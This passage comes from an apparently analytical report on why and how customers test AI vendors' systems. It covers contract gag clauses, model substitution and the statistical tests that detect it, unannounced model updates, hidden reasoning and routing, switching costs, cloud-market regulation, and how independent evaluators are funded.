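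The public can still learn how popular models perform on general tasks despite these clauses. The clauses are more likely to affect large organizations that read contracts before signing them and have much to lose if a vendor closes their account. These customers often have the most useful evidence because they use the systems for real work at a large scale. Nobody has measured how many of them decided against a test, or kept one private, because of a contract. A legal department's advice not to publish leaves no public record, so the number of published benchmarks cannot show that the clauses are harmless.

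### Gag clauses in health records

Hospitals went through a similar dispute over electronic health records. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that vendors' contracts shifted liability to hospitals and clinicians, even when staff had followed the vendor's instructions. Confidentiality terms also kept hospitals from telling one another about faults in the software. A hospital could find that a screen layout led doctors to order the wrong dose and be unable to warn others that used it.

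In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended that vendors let users share such information, including screenshots. In 2015 the news organization Politico obtained 11 contracts between health systems and major vendors, and 10 still had terms that could keep large amounts of information from the public. Vendors said the terms protected their intellectual property.

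Congress restricted gag clauses in contracts for health-record software through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The US government certifies this software, and hospitals need certified products to avoid cuts in some federal payments. As a condition of certification, the Act barred vendors from restricting what users say about a product's usability, security and ability to exchange data, or about their experience of using it. Detailed rules issued in 2020 let users share screenshots, with some limits, and required vendors to tell customers that they would not enforce existing gag clauses. Vendors could still restrict what users disclose about products in development and features that users don't see, much as AWS does for its test versions.

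The certification system gave the government leverage that it lacks over most AI products. A vendor of health-record software that ignored the rules could lose certification, and with it many of its customers. A startup that sells an uncertified AI scribe can keep whatever confidentiality terms its customers accept. Congress also took seven years to act after researchers documented the problem, even though faulty health software can injure patients. Companies that buy AI customer-service agents would probably find it harder to win similar protection.

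The rules made it safer for hospitals to share what they knew, but did not require them to test anything. University of Michigan researchers published their critical study of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, the year after the detailed rules, but critical studies of health-record software had appeared well before the rules. Independent hospitals still test much less than those in larger systems.

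## What customers can find out about the system they are served

Even when a contract allows testing, a customer can't plan a good test without knowing what the vendor has already measured, which model answers its requests, and when that model changes. Vendors often don't disclose some of this, sometimes for profit and sometimes because they don't know it themselves.

### What vendors write on fact sheets

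The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public-sector organizations, offers its members a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions to put to AI vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 39 completed sheets and interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, for answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance. None of the vendors that reported results had tested on a public dataset.

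One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A customer cannot learn from that figure how many cases the vendor tested or whether they resembled the customer's own. Other answers read more like advertising. One vendor promised to "revolutionize government operations", and another answered the question about performance by saying that staff spent 70% to 90% less time writing reports. That information is useful to a buyer, but it does not show whether the reports are accurate.

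Vendors gave several reasons for saying so little. Under public records laws, competitors may see whatever a vendor writes to an agency, and small firms in particular worried about legal issues. One vendor didn't want to describe its methods because "that's our edge". Others had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data that company had used to train it. Vendors also had little incentive to answer carefully, since the coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete. One agency employee told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know only how a product solved the problem.

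These reasons explain the gaps on training data better than they explain the missing test results, because a competitor can copy little from an error rate. A vendor could also cite trade secrets to hide poor results. Still, none of the reasons depends on how a vendor charges. Vendors may tell a customer more in private. A privacy specialist at one agency said a vendor had tried to answer properly because it "felt safe in the relationship". Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the sheet to start a conversation, and testing the system separately.

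### Whether customers get the model they pay for

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one advertised and billed, or an altered version of it. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. A reseller that billed for Sol at OpenAI's price and served Luna would keep $9.50 of every $10. It could also serve a quantized copy of the advertised model, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision and so needs less memory and computation.

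The customer sees only the answers, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. One mismatched answer therefore proves nothing, and an outsider needs a statistical test:

1. The tester collects reference outputs by sending the same prompts many times, with the same settings, to the vendor's service and to a copy of the model that the tester trusts.
2. The tester calculates how far the two sets of answers differ. Suppose the prompt asks for a color, and the trusted copy answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the vendor's service answers each half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match 68% of the time, two from the vendor match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The comparison statistic is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the two services behaved identically, it would be about 0. For longer answers, the tester compares them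 token by token.
3. The tester works out how large the statistic could get by chance, by mixing all the answers together, dealing them into two random piles and recalculating, perhaps 1,000 times.
4. The tester picks a false-positive rate, usually 5%. If no more than 5% of the random deals produce a number as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the two services differ.

At that rate, the test wrongly flags one honest vendor in 20. A customer that ran it every month on an honest vendor would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

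Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this test, devised by other researchers, on models with public weights. With smaller models, it caught a quantized copy less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is how often it would wrongly flag an honest vendor. It did better with larger models, but a vendor could evade it by serving the quantized copy for only a fifth of requests.

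Customers can also ask a model its name, but this fails if the vendor has secretly instructed it to give another one. They can run a public benchmark, but the vendor can recognize the questions and send only those to the real model. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%. A loss that small may not matter much to a customer, though the customer would still be paying for computing the vendor did not do.

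Cai and colleagues found a stronger signal in log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, but many vendors do not release them. The most reliable method was secure hardware that lets a customer verify which model is running. In a trial with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3%. But the vendor has to install it, so customers cannot use it to check a vendor that refuses.

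*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much cheaper test for relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. The test relies on models favoring certain options when asked to choose at random from a list. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question, usually from the official service. For example, if the official model picks blue 70% of the time, a relay that serves the same model will usually return between 29 and 41 blues in 50 tries, so a count of 20 would look suspicious. The test combines the evidence from all five questions and aims for a false-positive rate of 5%.

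The experiments covered all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four models studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. It cost between 0.3 and 5 cents to run, plus at most 96 cents for the reference answers, which the tester can reuse.

The test cannot distinguish a different model from the same model with different settings. When the researchers kept DeepSeek's model but added an instruction such as answering in lowercase, the test flagged it at least 99% of the time. A relay that recognized the five questions could also pass by forwarding them to the genuine model. The researchers already knew which model was answering when they ran the test, so their results don't show how many relays cheat.

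*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three resellers that offer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek without disclosing where they get them. In 11 of 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one for sale. What two resellers sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. In trials on known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, which would account for fewer than one of the 11 cases.

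Four of the 11 cases do not look like cost-cutting, because the match was a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers but got only about 37% of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers could not establish why, and a customer that checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem.

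These resellers are far from typical vendors. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 of them, 15 of which had anonymous operators. Many users were researchers in places such as China, where the official services are not available, so they lack the access to the official model that they would need to check a reseller.

No independent copy of the model exists for customers that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can compare the vendor's answers only with its earlier ones.

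### How a past evaluation expires

An evaluation describes a system as it was on the day of the test. Vendors can later change a hosted model's weights, safety rules or supporting software without changing its name. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant told to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, it occasionally ignores this instruction. It produces no error messages, and the company notices only weeks later, when customer satisfaction falls. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that after such an update, a company's compliance documents may describe a model it no longer uses.

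Researchers already disagreed about how to measure such changes in 2023. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and initially reported that its accuracy at saying whether a number was prime had fallen from about 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", so neither could really do the task. The test showed a large change in the model's behavior, but it did not show a change in ability. Customers whose software depended on the old behavior would have had trouble even if the model's ability was unchanged.

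*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a larger search for unannounced changes. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, spread over 29 of the 189 services. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

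This tracking costs about 14 cents a year per service, but it needs log probabilities and can pick up changes too small to affect a customer's work. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers and costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives. The paper reports tests of the method on 131 services. Customers could use either method to decide when to repeat their own tests, which are much more expensive.

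Anthropic has twice explained a drop in quality that users had noticed. According to its *Model output quality* (2025), one bug worsened a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic said that users' reports helped it find the bugs, and that it never lowers quality on purpose because of demand or for any other reason.

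Complaints returned in early 2026, mostly about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described users comparing outputs and benchmarks to work out what had changed. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote on GitHub that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money or computing power. Axios also suggested that people might simply have got used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws.

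In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| In effect | Change | Anthropic's reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort | Long waits that made the program look frozen | Users found it less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Deleting old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | Faster and cheaper restarts | A bug kept deleting reasoning, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
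| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to write less | The new model was wordy | One evaluation fell by 3% |

Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company thanked users who had sent feedback or posted specific examples that others could repeat. To detect a fall in success rate from 90% to 87% on its own tasks, a customer would need about 1,800 graded results from before the change and another 1,800 from after it. Few customers keep that many, so a handful of good examples may be the best evidence they can offer.

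The changes did not affect Anthropic's API. A company that tested Claude through the API every week would have seen steady scores while its programmers got worse results in Claude Code. Customers therefore need to test the product their staff use as well as the model behind it.

### Hidden reasoning and automatic routing

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers often cannot read it. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the blogger McCanna describes looking for this reasoning in the session logs on his computer and finding only encrypted text. Citing Anthropic's documentation, he writes that the API returns a summary and that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text.

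Customers who can't see a model's full reasoning have a harder time finding out why an answer was wrong. An AI that rejects a valid insurance claim may have misread the policy or made an arithmetic mistake, and a summary of its reasoning may leave out the step that would show which. These customers also can't check the bill, because vendors generally charge for reasoning as output. At $40 per million tokens, a 500-token answer that follows 4,500 tokens of reasoning costs 20 cents, but the customer can see only 2 cents' worth of text. This makes it even harder to catch a vendor that misreports its token counts.

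When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding their full reasoning from users. It wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users such unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage, since rivals could use the reasoning to train their own models. That last reason is commercial, but it would apply just as much to a vendor whose customers all tested its systems carefully.

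Automatic routing creates a different problem, because a customer may ask for one model and get an answer from another. *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, cites Claude Fable 5 as an example, which passed some sensitive requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that it notified the user when this happened, and the API response named the model that had answered. Cursor, which makes programming software, has a router that picks a model based on the difficulty and subject of each request, and early users reportedly saved 30% to 50%.

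Vendors use routing for safety and to cut costs, and customers can share in the savings. But testing the main model alone does not measure the accuracy of the whole service. Suppose Fable 5 handles 90% of a hospital's requests and gets 95% of them right, while Opus 4.8 handles the other 10%, the sensitive ones, and gets 80% right. Overall accuracy is 93.5%, but the error rate is four times as high on the sensitive requests, where errors may do the most harm. A hospital can see this difference if it records which model answered each request. If the vendor does not reveal the model, the hospital would need a test with many sensitive requests, and would have to repeat it whenever the routing rules changed.

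### What pinned versions and retirement notices give back

Some vendors let customers pin a version by requesting a dated copy of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of whatever the vendor currently calls GPT-5. The customer's last evaluation then stays relevant for longer. When a new version comes out, the customer can run both on the same tasks and switch when ready. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets the customer's standards. These checks only work while the vendor still offers the old version.

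The system can change even when a customer pins a specific model version. The bugs Anthropic reported in 2025 made existing models give worse answers, so pinning would not necessarily have protected a customer. In Claude Code, the software around the model changed too.

Vendors also withdraw old versions, partly because keeping them available ties up computing power. The length of notice determines how much testing a customer can do. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), DeepSeek gave about four days' notice in September 2026 that requests for its V4 Pro model would go to the smaller V4.1 Flash from 14 September. It gave no date for a new Pro model.

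At the marking rate used earlier, one person could check about 640 answers in those four days. That is enough to discover that Flash is much worse at a task, but not that it is two points worse. DeepSeek said that Flash did better in the company's own tests, and it charged Flash's price, which for output is about a third of V4 Pro's. Because customers paid less and knew about the change, the change is hard to see as concealment for profit. But they lost the model they had tested, and software that requested V4 Pro would keep running without any error to prompt a new test.

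### When silence pays the vendor

How much a vendor gains from an unnoticed change depends on how it charges. Under a flat fee, it keeps whatever it saves by making a model reason less. Under a per-token price, less reasoning also lowers the customer's bill, so the vendor profits mainly by charging the old price for a model that is cheaper to run.

Outcome-based pricing protects customers less than it seems to. In the earlier example, Zendesk kept $6,000 a month for resolving 6,000 of a shop's 10,000 requests. Suppose it switched to a model that cost 10 cents per request instead of 30 and resolved only 5,500. Zendesk would then keep $7,250 a month, and 500 more requests would go unresolved. It could do this without misleading anyone, because the shop pays for resolutions, not for a particular model.

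Anthropic's changes to Claude Code partly fit the flat-fee explanation, since lower effort and shorter answers both use less computing power. But Anthropic told users about the lower effort setting, let them raise it, and restored the old default when they complained. The bug that deleted reasoning probably cost Anthropic money, because its servers had to process the same text again. Anthropic denied that a shortage of computing power caused the changes, but outsiders cannot verify this.

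Some unannounced changes have nothing to do with revenue. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the instructions given to Grok, xAI's chatbot, on X.

According to 商傳媒, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model hosts, may use hosts that run models at lower precision unless the customer turns this off. OpenRouter discloses the setting, and the customer may get a lower price in return, but a customer that never looks at it could test one version of a model and then receive another. 商傳媒 suggests that US rules against deceptive business practices could apply to a vendor that hides such a default deep in its documentation.

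## Switching costs and the value of testing

A customer that notices a drop in quality, or a better system elsewhere, can switch vendors. If switching would cost more than the customer would gain, it will stay, and may decide that testing was pointless. A vendor could therefore discourage evaluation by making its product hard to leave, even if it allows benchmarking. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how switching costs affect prices, and a small extension of their reasoning shows how these costs affect testing.

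### Low prices first, high prices later

Suppose two vendors sell equally good systems that cost $50,000 a year to supply. A customer will use one for two years, and switching vendors would cost it $30,000. In the second year the rival cannot charge less than $50,000 without losing money, so switching would cost the customer at least $80,000, including the rival's price. The current vendor can charge just under that and make about $30,000. Both vendors foresee this, so each will lose up to $30,000 in the first year to win the customer, and competition pushes the first-year price down to $20,000.

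| | Year 1 price | Year 2 price | Customer pays in total | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Switching cost, fierce competition in year 1 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Switching cost, weaker competition in year 1 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 |

In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Paul Klemperer (2005) calls the low introductory price and the higher later price the "bargain" and "rip-off" prices. In the simplest models, the early discount offsets the later increase and the customer loses nothing. Klemperer expects that the discount will more commonly be smaller than the increase, leaving the customer worse off. Customers who know that the price will rise care less about today's discount, so vendors have less reason to offer one. A vendor that loses this year's contest can also expect to win some of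 its rival's less attached customers later, so it has less reason to compete hard now.

In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006, published as a handbook chapter in 2007), Farrell and Klemperer likewise conclude that switching costs usually raise profits and discourage vendors from competing for each other's existing customers. The support is mostly theoretical. Klemperer found little convincing data from real markets, though a few laboratory experiments were consistent with this conclusion.

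A vendor with a captive customer can also let quality fall instead of raising the price. The customer in the example would tolerate a loss of up to $30,000 from either. It would see a price rise on its next invoice, but it would have to test the system to detect a fall in quality. If it never tested, it could lose much more than $30,000 before it thought of leaving.

A vendor can exploit captive customers more if it can charge them a different price from new ones. A vendor that publishes one price per token cannot raise it for old customers without also putting off new ones. But vendors often negotiate prices for managed services and large contracts with each customer, and Farrell and Klemperer expect the bargain-then-rip-off pattern to be clearest when prices are set individually.

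SAP, which makes the software that many large companies use for accounts and supplies, has made its AI agent tool Joule Studio 2.0 free until the end of 2026. CIO Dive reported that the analyst firm Forrester expects "a metered tollbooth" in 2027, meaning that customers would be charged by use. The free period is a good time for customers to test the tool, because they have not yet built much on it.

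### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose a company already uses one vendor's AI system, and a $50,000 test of the alternatives has a 30% chance of finding one that would be worth $400,000 more over the years the company expects to use it. If moving costs S, the company gains 400,000 − S when the test succeeds and nothing when it doesn't. As long as S is below $400,000, the expected value of the test is

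0.3 × (400,000 − S) − 50,000

| Cost of switching (S) | Gain from moving, if the test finds a better system | Expected value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400,000 | $70,000 |
| $100,000 | $300,000 | $40,000 |
| About $233,000 | $167,000 | $0 |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | −$20,000 |
| $400,000 or more | None, so it stays | −$50,000 |

If S is $300,000, the company would gain $100,000 by moving to the better system, but it never finds this out because the test isn't worth paying for. When S is between $233,000 and $400,000, the company stays because it doesn't test, which an outsider could easily mistake for satisfaction.

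A modest rise in switching costs can therefore be very profitable for a vendor. If S rises from $200,000 to $250,000, the value of the test falls from $10,000 to −$5,000, and the company stops testing. The vendor no longer faces a 30% chance of losing the account, which is worth $150,000 to it if the account brings in $500,000 of profit. Klemperer notes that companies do spend money to make their products incompatible with others, as when Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors' blades would not fit.

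Some switching costs, though, come from a system's usefulness rather than a vendor's attempt to trap customers. A system that connects to a company's calendar, files and customer records is harder to leave because it does more for the company.

The company can also run a cheaper test. Suppose a rougher test costs $10,000 and has a 20% chance of finding the better system. At S = $300,000, its expected value is 0.2 × 100,000 − 10,000 = $10,000, while the full test loses money on average. The best time for an expensive test is before the first contract, when the company has no switching cost to pay.

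### What a test can win without a move

The calculation undervalues testing because it assumes that a company would use a test only to find a replacement. With S at $300,000, a company that finds the better system could instead show the results to its current vendor. If the vendor makes $500,000 on the account, it would do better to offer a $200,000 discount than to lose the account, and the company would do better to accept than to switch and gain $100,000. The possibility of that discount raises the value of the test from −$20,000 to $10,000. This works only if the vendor believes that the company might leave, and a vendor that helped build the system may know quite well what leaving would cost.

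A test can also show where a customer needs better safeguards. A clinic that finds its AI scribe often gets drug names wrong can keep the scribe and have a nurse check the names. If a $50,000 test has a 50% chance of finding a fault, and correcting that fault would save $150,000, the test has an expected net value of $25,000 even for a customer that will never change vendors.

Sometimes the right response to a poor test result is to use the system less, for example by keeping it for simple requests and giving the rest back to staff. That result is worth less to a customer that pays by the seat than to one that pays by the token, because using the system less doesn't lower the seat fee until renewal.

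A customer can also save money without changing vendors. The company in the earlier example would save $291,600 a year by using a cheaper model that cuts its monthly bill from $36,000 to $11,700. If its current vendor sells that model, the company may only have to adjust some instructions and check the results.

A customer that can't leave should therefore usually still test. But some customers seem to conclude that if they can't leave, there is no point in testing. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 500 IT decision makers about digital platforms in general. One client executive told BCG that their company did not consider switching even when platforms underperformed, because "the disruption wouldn't be worth it". That is only one person's remark, and in the same study, 70% of respondents said they were actively looking at alternatives and 79% thought their platforms were worth the money.

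### What a customer has to rebuild

The cost of leaving an AI vendor depends on how much the customer has built around its system:

- Prompts are the written instructions that tell a model how to do a job. Companies adjust them over months to suit one model's habits. The blogger Tian Pan, in *The Hidden Switching Costs of LLM Vendor Lock-In*, gives the example of a long prompt written for Claude, which responds well to sections marked with tags, that does worse on a GPT model used to headings. The damage tends to appear on long documents and ambiguous requests, so a quick trial can miss it.
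- Fine-tuned models have had extra training on the customer's own examples. When a vendor does the training, the customer can usually take its examples elsewhere but not the resulting model, so it has to pay for the training again.
- Search indexes let a system find relevant passages in the customer's documents. They store each passage as a list of numbers, and two vendors' numbers are not comparable. Pan estimates that reprocessing 50 million documents would take several days and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A company can avoid this by changing only the model that writes the answers and keeping the old index, though it then has two vendors.
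- Agent workflows include the steps an agent follows, its logins and its connections to other programs.
- Staff learn which requests a system handles well and when to distrust it, and have to learn this again with a new one.

Free or cheap software can translate requests between vendors' APIs, so connecting to a new vendor is rarely the problem. Pan roughly estimates that this software removes about a fifth of the cost of switching.

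Pan also points out that a customer's own tests can favor the system it already has. Suppose the current model gets 88 of 100 test questions right, all in the format the customer's software expects. A rival gets 92 right, but puts ten of those answers in a different format, and the scoring program marks them wrong. The rival scores 82, though one more line of instructions might have fixed the format. A customer can guard against this by designing its tests around how it will use the answers, and by spending a few hours adjusting each rival before scoring it.

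Switching costs differ greatly between plain API access and a managed agent. With API access, the customer holds the prompts, test cases and code, and moving a simple task might cost $30,000. With a managed agent, the vendor may hold the workflows, the conversation history and the knowledge of why its engineers built things as they did. If moving then costs $350,000, the $50,000 test that is worth $61,000 to the API customer loses $35,000 for the managed one, even though the system and the odds of finding something better are the same.

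Switching costs are the clearest way a vendor's arrangement could lead customers to test less. The vendor is not entirely to blame, because a customer who buys a managed service also avoids the work of building the system. An API customer with an index of 50 million documents and 40 carefully adjusted prompts may find it just as hard to switch. A managed-service customer can also lower its switching costs in advance by asking for copies of its workflows and logs in formats that another vendor could use.

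The relevant switching cost is the cost of moving minus the cost of staying, and staying also costs money when a vendor retires a model. Suppose moving would cost $240,000. In a normal year the test is worth −$2,000, so the company doesn't run it. If the vendor retires the model and adapting to its replacement would cost $80,000, the extra cost of moving falls to $160,000 and the test is worth $22,000.

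### What companies report about moving

Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*, reports a Zapier survey of 542 US executives and other decision makers whose organizations paid for at least one AI vendor. Of these, 89% thought they could switch vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. Two-thirds had already tried to migrate. Of those, 42% said the migration went smoothly, and 58% said it either failed or took significantly more effort than expected.

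Zapier sells software that connects companies' programs and lets them swap AI models, so it gains when companies worry about lock-in, and the article recommends its product throughout. Flanigan treats the results as a sign that executives are too optimistic, but some may have learned from a difficult migration how to switch faster. About 38% of all respondents had been through a difficult migration, but only 11% thought a switch would take more than four weeks. So at least 27% had struggled and still expected a switch to take four weeks or less. The survey also combines failed migrations with ones that were only laborious, and a respondent could count replacing a chatbot subscription as a migration.

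The most striking figure may be that two-thirds had tried at all. Customers who thought themselves trapped would not have bothered.

More than seven in ten executives in the IBM survey expected a switch to be difficult, which is compatible with this, since a difficult switch can still take less than a month. IBM also found that 73% of the executives' companies deliberately used several AI vendors, though it attributed this more to practical reasons, such as old systems, than to strategy. According to CIO Dive, only 9% of companies had an excellent understanding of how they depended on their vendors.

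Using several vendors does not always make it easier to leave one. If a company uses one vendor for programming and another for customer service, it has two sets of switching costs and learns little about how either would do the other's job. If it sends the same kind of request to both, it has already incurred much of the cost of switching and can compare them on real work every day. The surveys do not separate these cases. In Zapier's survey, 44% of respondents said they used several vendors to spread risk, which sounds more like the second case but may not be.

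Changes in vendors' market shares can also mislead. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on AI, $40 million of it with one vendor, and total spending grows by 30%. If all the new money goes to rivals, the vendor's share falls from 40% to 31% even though no customer has left. Better evidence would come from records of whether the same customers move existing work from one vendor's API to another's, or only send new work elsewhere.

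Falling prices can offset the effect of switching costs on the value of testing. When a rival offers the same quality for less, the gain from switching grows, and a test that found no worthwhile alternative a year ago may find one now. If the gain in the earlier example rose from $400,000 to $600,000, the test would pay for itself at any switching cost up to about $433,000. But if the current vendor cuts its prices at the same pace, the price gap stays the same. The customer then gets most of the benefit of competition without testing anything, though it still won't know whether it needs such an expensive model.

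### What regulators found in cloud services

Competition authorities have studied lock-in much more closely in cloud services, where companies rent computing power and storage, than in AI. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that less than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and AWS each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing infrastructure, and that both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Microsoft's share had grown since 2020 and AWS's had shrunk, even though very few customers switched.

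The CMA blamed commercial and technical barriers. Providers charged customers egress fees to move their data out, which most affected smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Services' features also differed so much that customers could not easily compare or substitute them, and staff trained on one cloud lacked the skills for another. Many customers thought the costs of switching outweighed the benefits, and companies that don't test the AI systems they buy reason the same way.

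The CMA was less critical of other pricing practices. Many providers give discounts to customers that promise to spend a certain amount, and some give free credits to new ones. The CMA found that neither of these apparent ways of tying customers down was harming competition, partly because rivals could profitably compete against the discounts. It warned that credits could become a problem if they grew.

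In March 2026 the CMA held off on a formal investigation of the cloud market while the two companies made voluntary changes. The companies agreed to stop charging UK customers egress fees when they switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower the fees for customers that use several clouds. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition regime* (2026) adds that AI coding agents should reduce the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree". If such agents halved a $300,000 switching cost, the test in the earlier example would gain $25,000 instead of losing $20,000.

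*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped the switching fees and connected their data centers directly to Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems from one cloud to another. In November it began collecting evidence from developers on both subjects (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). Logins matter for AI agents too, because an agent that books travel or updates records needs permission to access each program it uses.

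The European Union reached a similar view of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, AWS and Azure. In June 2026, the European Commission described apparent lock-in and high switching costs in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). On 8 December, it confirmed its position and designated both services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest platforms. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* identifies proprietary technical features in particular as an obstacle to switching.

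In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited part in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected this to change. Eleven months later the Commission called the two companies' AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor in cloud purchases. The two authorities looked at different markets at different times, so both may have been right.

Neither finding shows that customers are stuck with an AI model. A cloud holds a company's data and runs its programs, while a company that uses a model through a plain API may have little stored with the vendor. The rate of less than 1% a year therefore probably understates how readily customers could change models. The rate is a better guide to managed agents, which also store data and depend on logins and connections. A company tied to one cloud may also test only the models its provider sells.

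A vendor whose software holds a company's records can make such comparisons even harder. CIO Dive reported Forrester's warning that SAP's 2026 changes to its API rules would restrict other companies' AI agents and large extractions of data. A customer can't fairly test a rival vendor's invoice-processing agent if the agent can't access the invoices.

The CMA has raised a similar concern about Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant works inside Word, Excel and the rest of Office. In October it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA set rules for the company. It also plans to examine whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft replied that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with others. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling.

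## Independent evaluators and who pays them

A small clinic may be right not to test an AI system itself, but it could still read the results of tests run by a third-party evaluator, an organization that is neither the system's vendor nor its customer. Such an evaluator could supply its results to thousands of customers. But someone has to pay the evaluator, and the company with the most money and the strongest interest in the result is usually the vendor.

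### One test for many customers

If the 100 hospitals in the earlier example each ran the same $20,000 test, they would spend $2 million in total. One evaluator could run it once, for the equivalent of $200 a hospital. It would probably also do it better, because it could compare rival systems side by side and would get a lot of practice at scoring them. But hospitals can read a published result without paying, so the evaluator has no easy way to collect the $200.

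The evaluator could sell the results instead. At $500 a copy, it would cover its costs by selling to 40 hospitals, but it would have to withhold the results from the other 60. Buyers also share their copies. Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until about 1970, then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. *The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2010) gives cheap photocopying as one likely reason.

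Charging the vendor solves the problem of collecting payment, since a vendor with a good system gains from a good result. But it also gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. If an evaluator earns $50,000 a year from each of ten vendors and one leaves after a harsh report, the evaluator loses that income, while the customers it saved from a bad system pay it nothing. A vendor can also hire three evaluators and publish only the most flattering report.

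An evaluator paid from a common pool gets the same fee whatever it finds. If the pool were funded by a 0.1% levy on AI bills, a customer that spends $36,000 a month would pay $432 a year, and 100 such customers would fund two $20,000 tests a year. But someone would need the power to make everyone contribute, and vendors that controlled the pool could still steer money away from tests likely to embarrass them.

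Governments can fund evaluations with taxes, but they tend to test for the risks that worry them. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines whether three OpenAI models could break into a realistic company network on their own. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how the public versions behave. A government preparing for the worst case needs these results, but a shop choosing a customer-service agent learns almost nothing from them.

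Donations are another source of funding, and they can come from people who work for AI developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the US nonprofit evaluator received no money from AI developers themselves in 2025, but that unrestricted donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue and those from OpenAI employees 6%. Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

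### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

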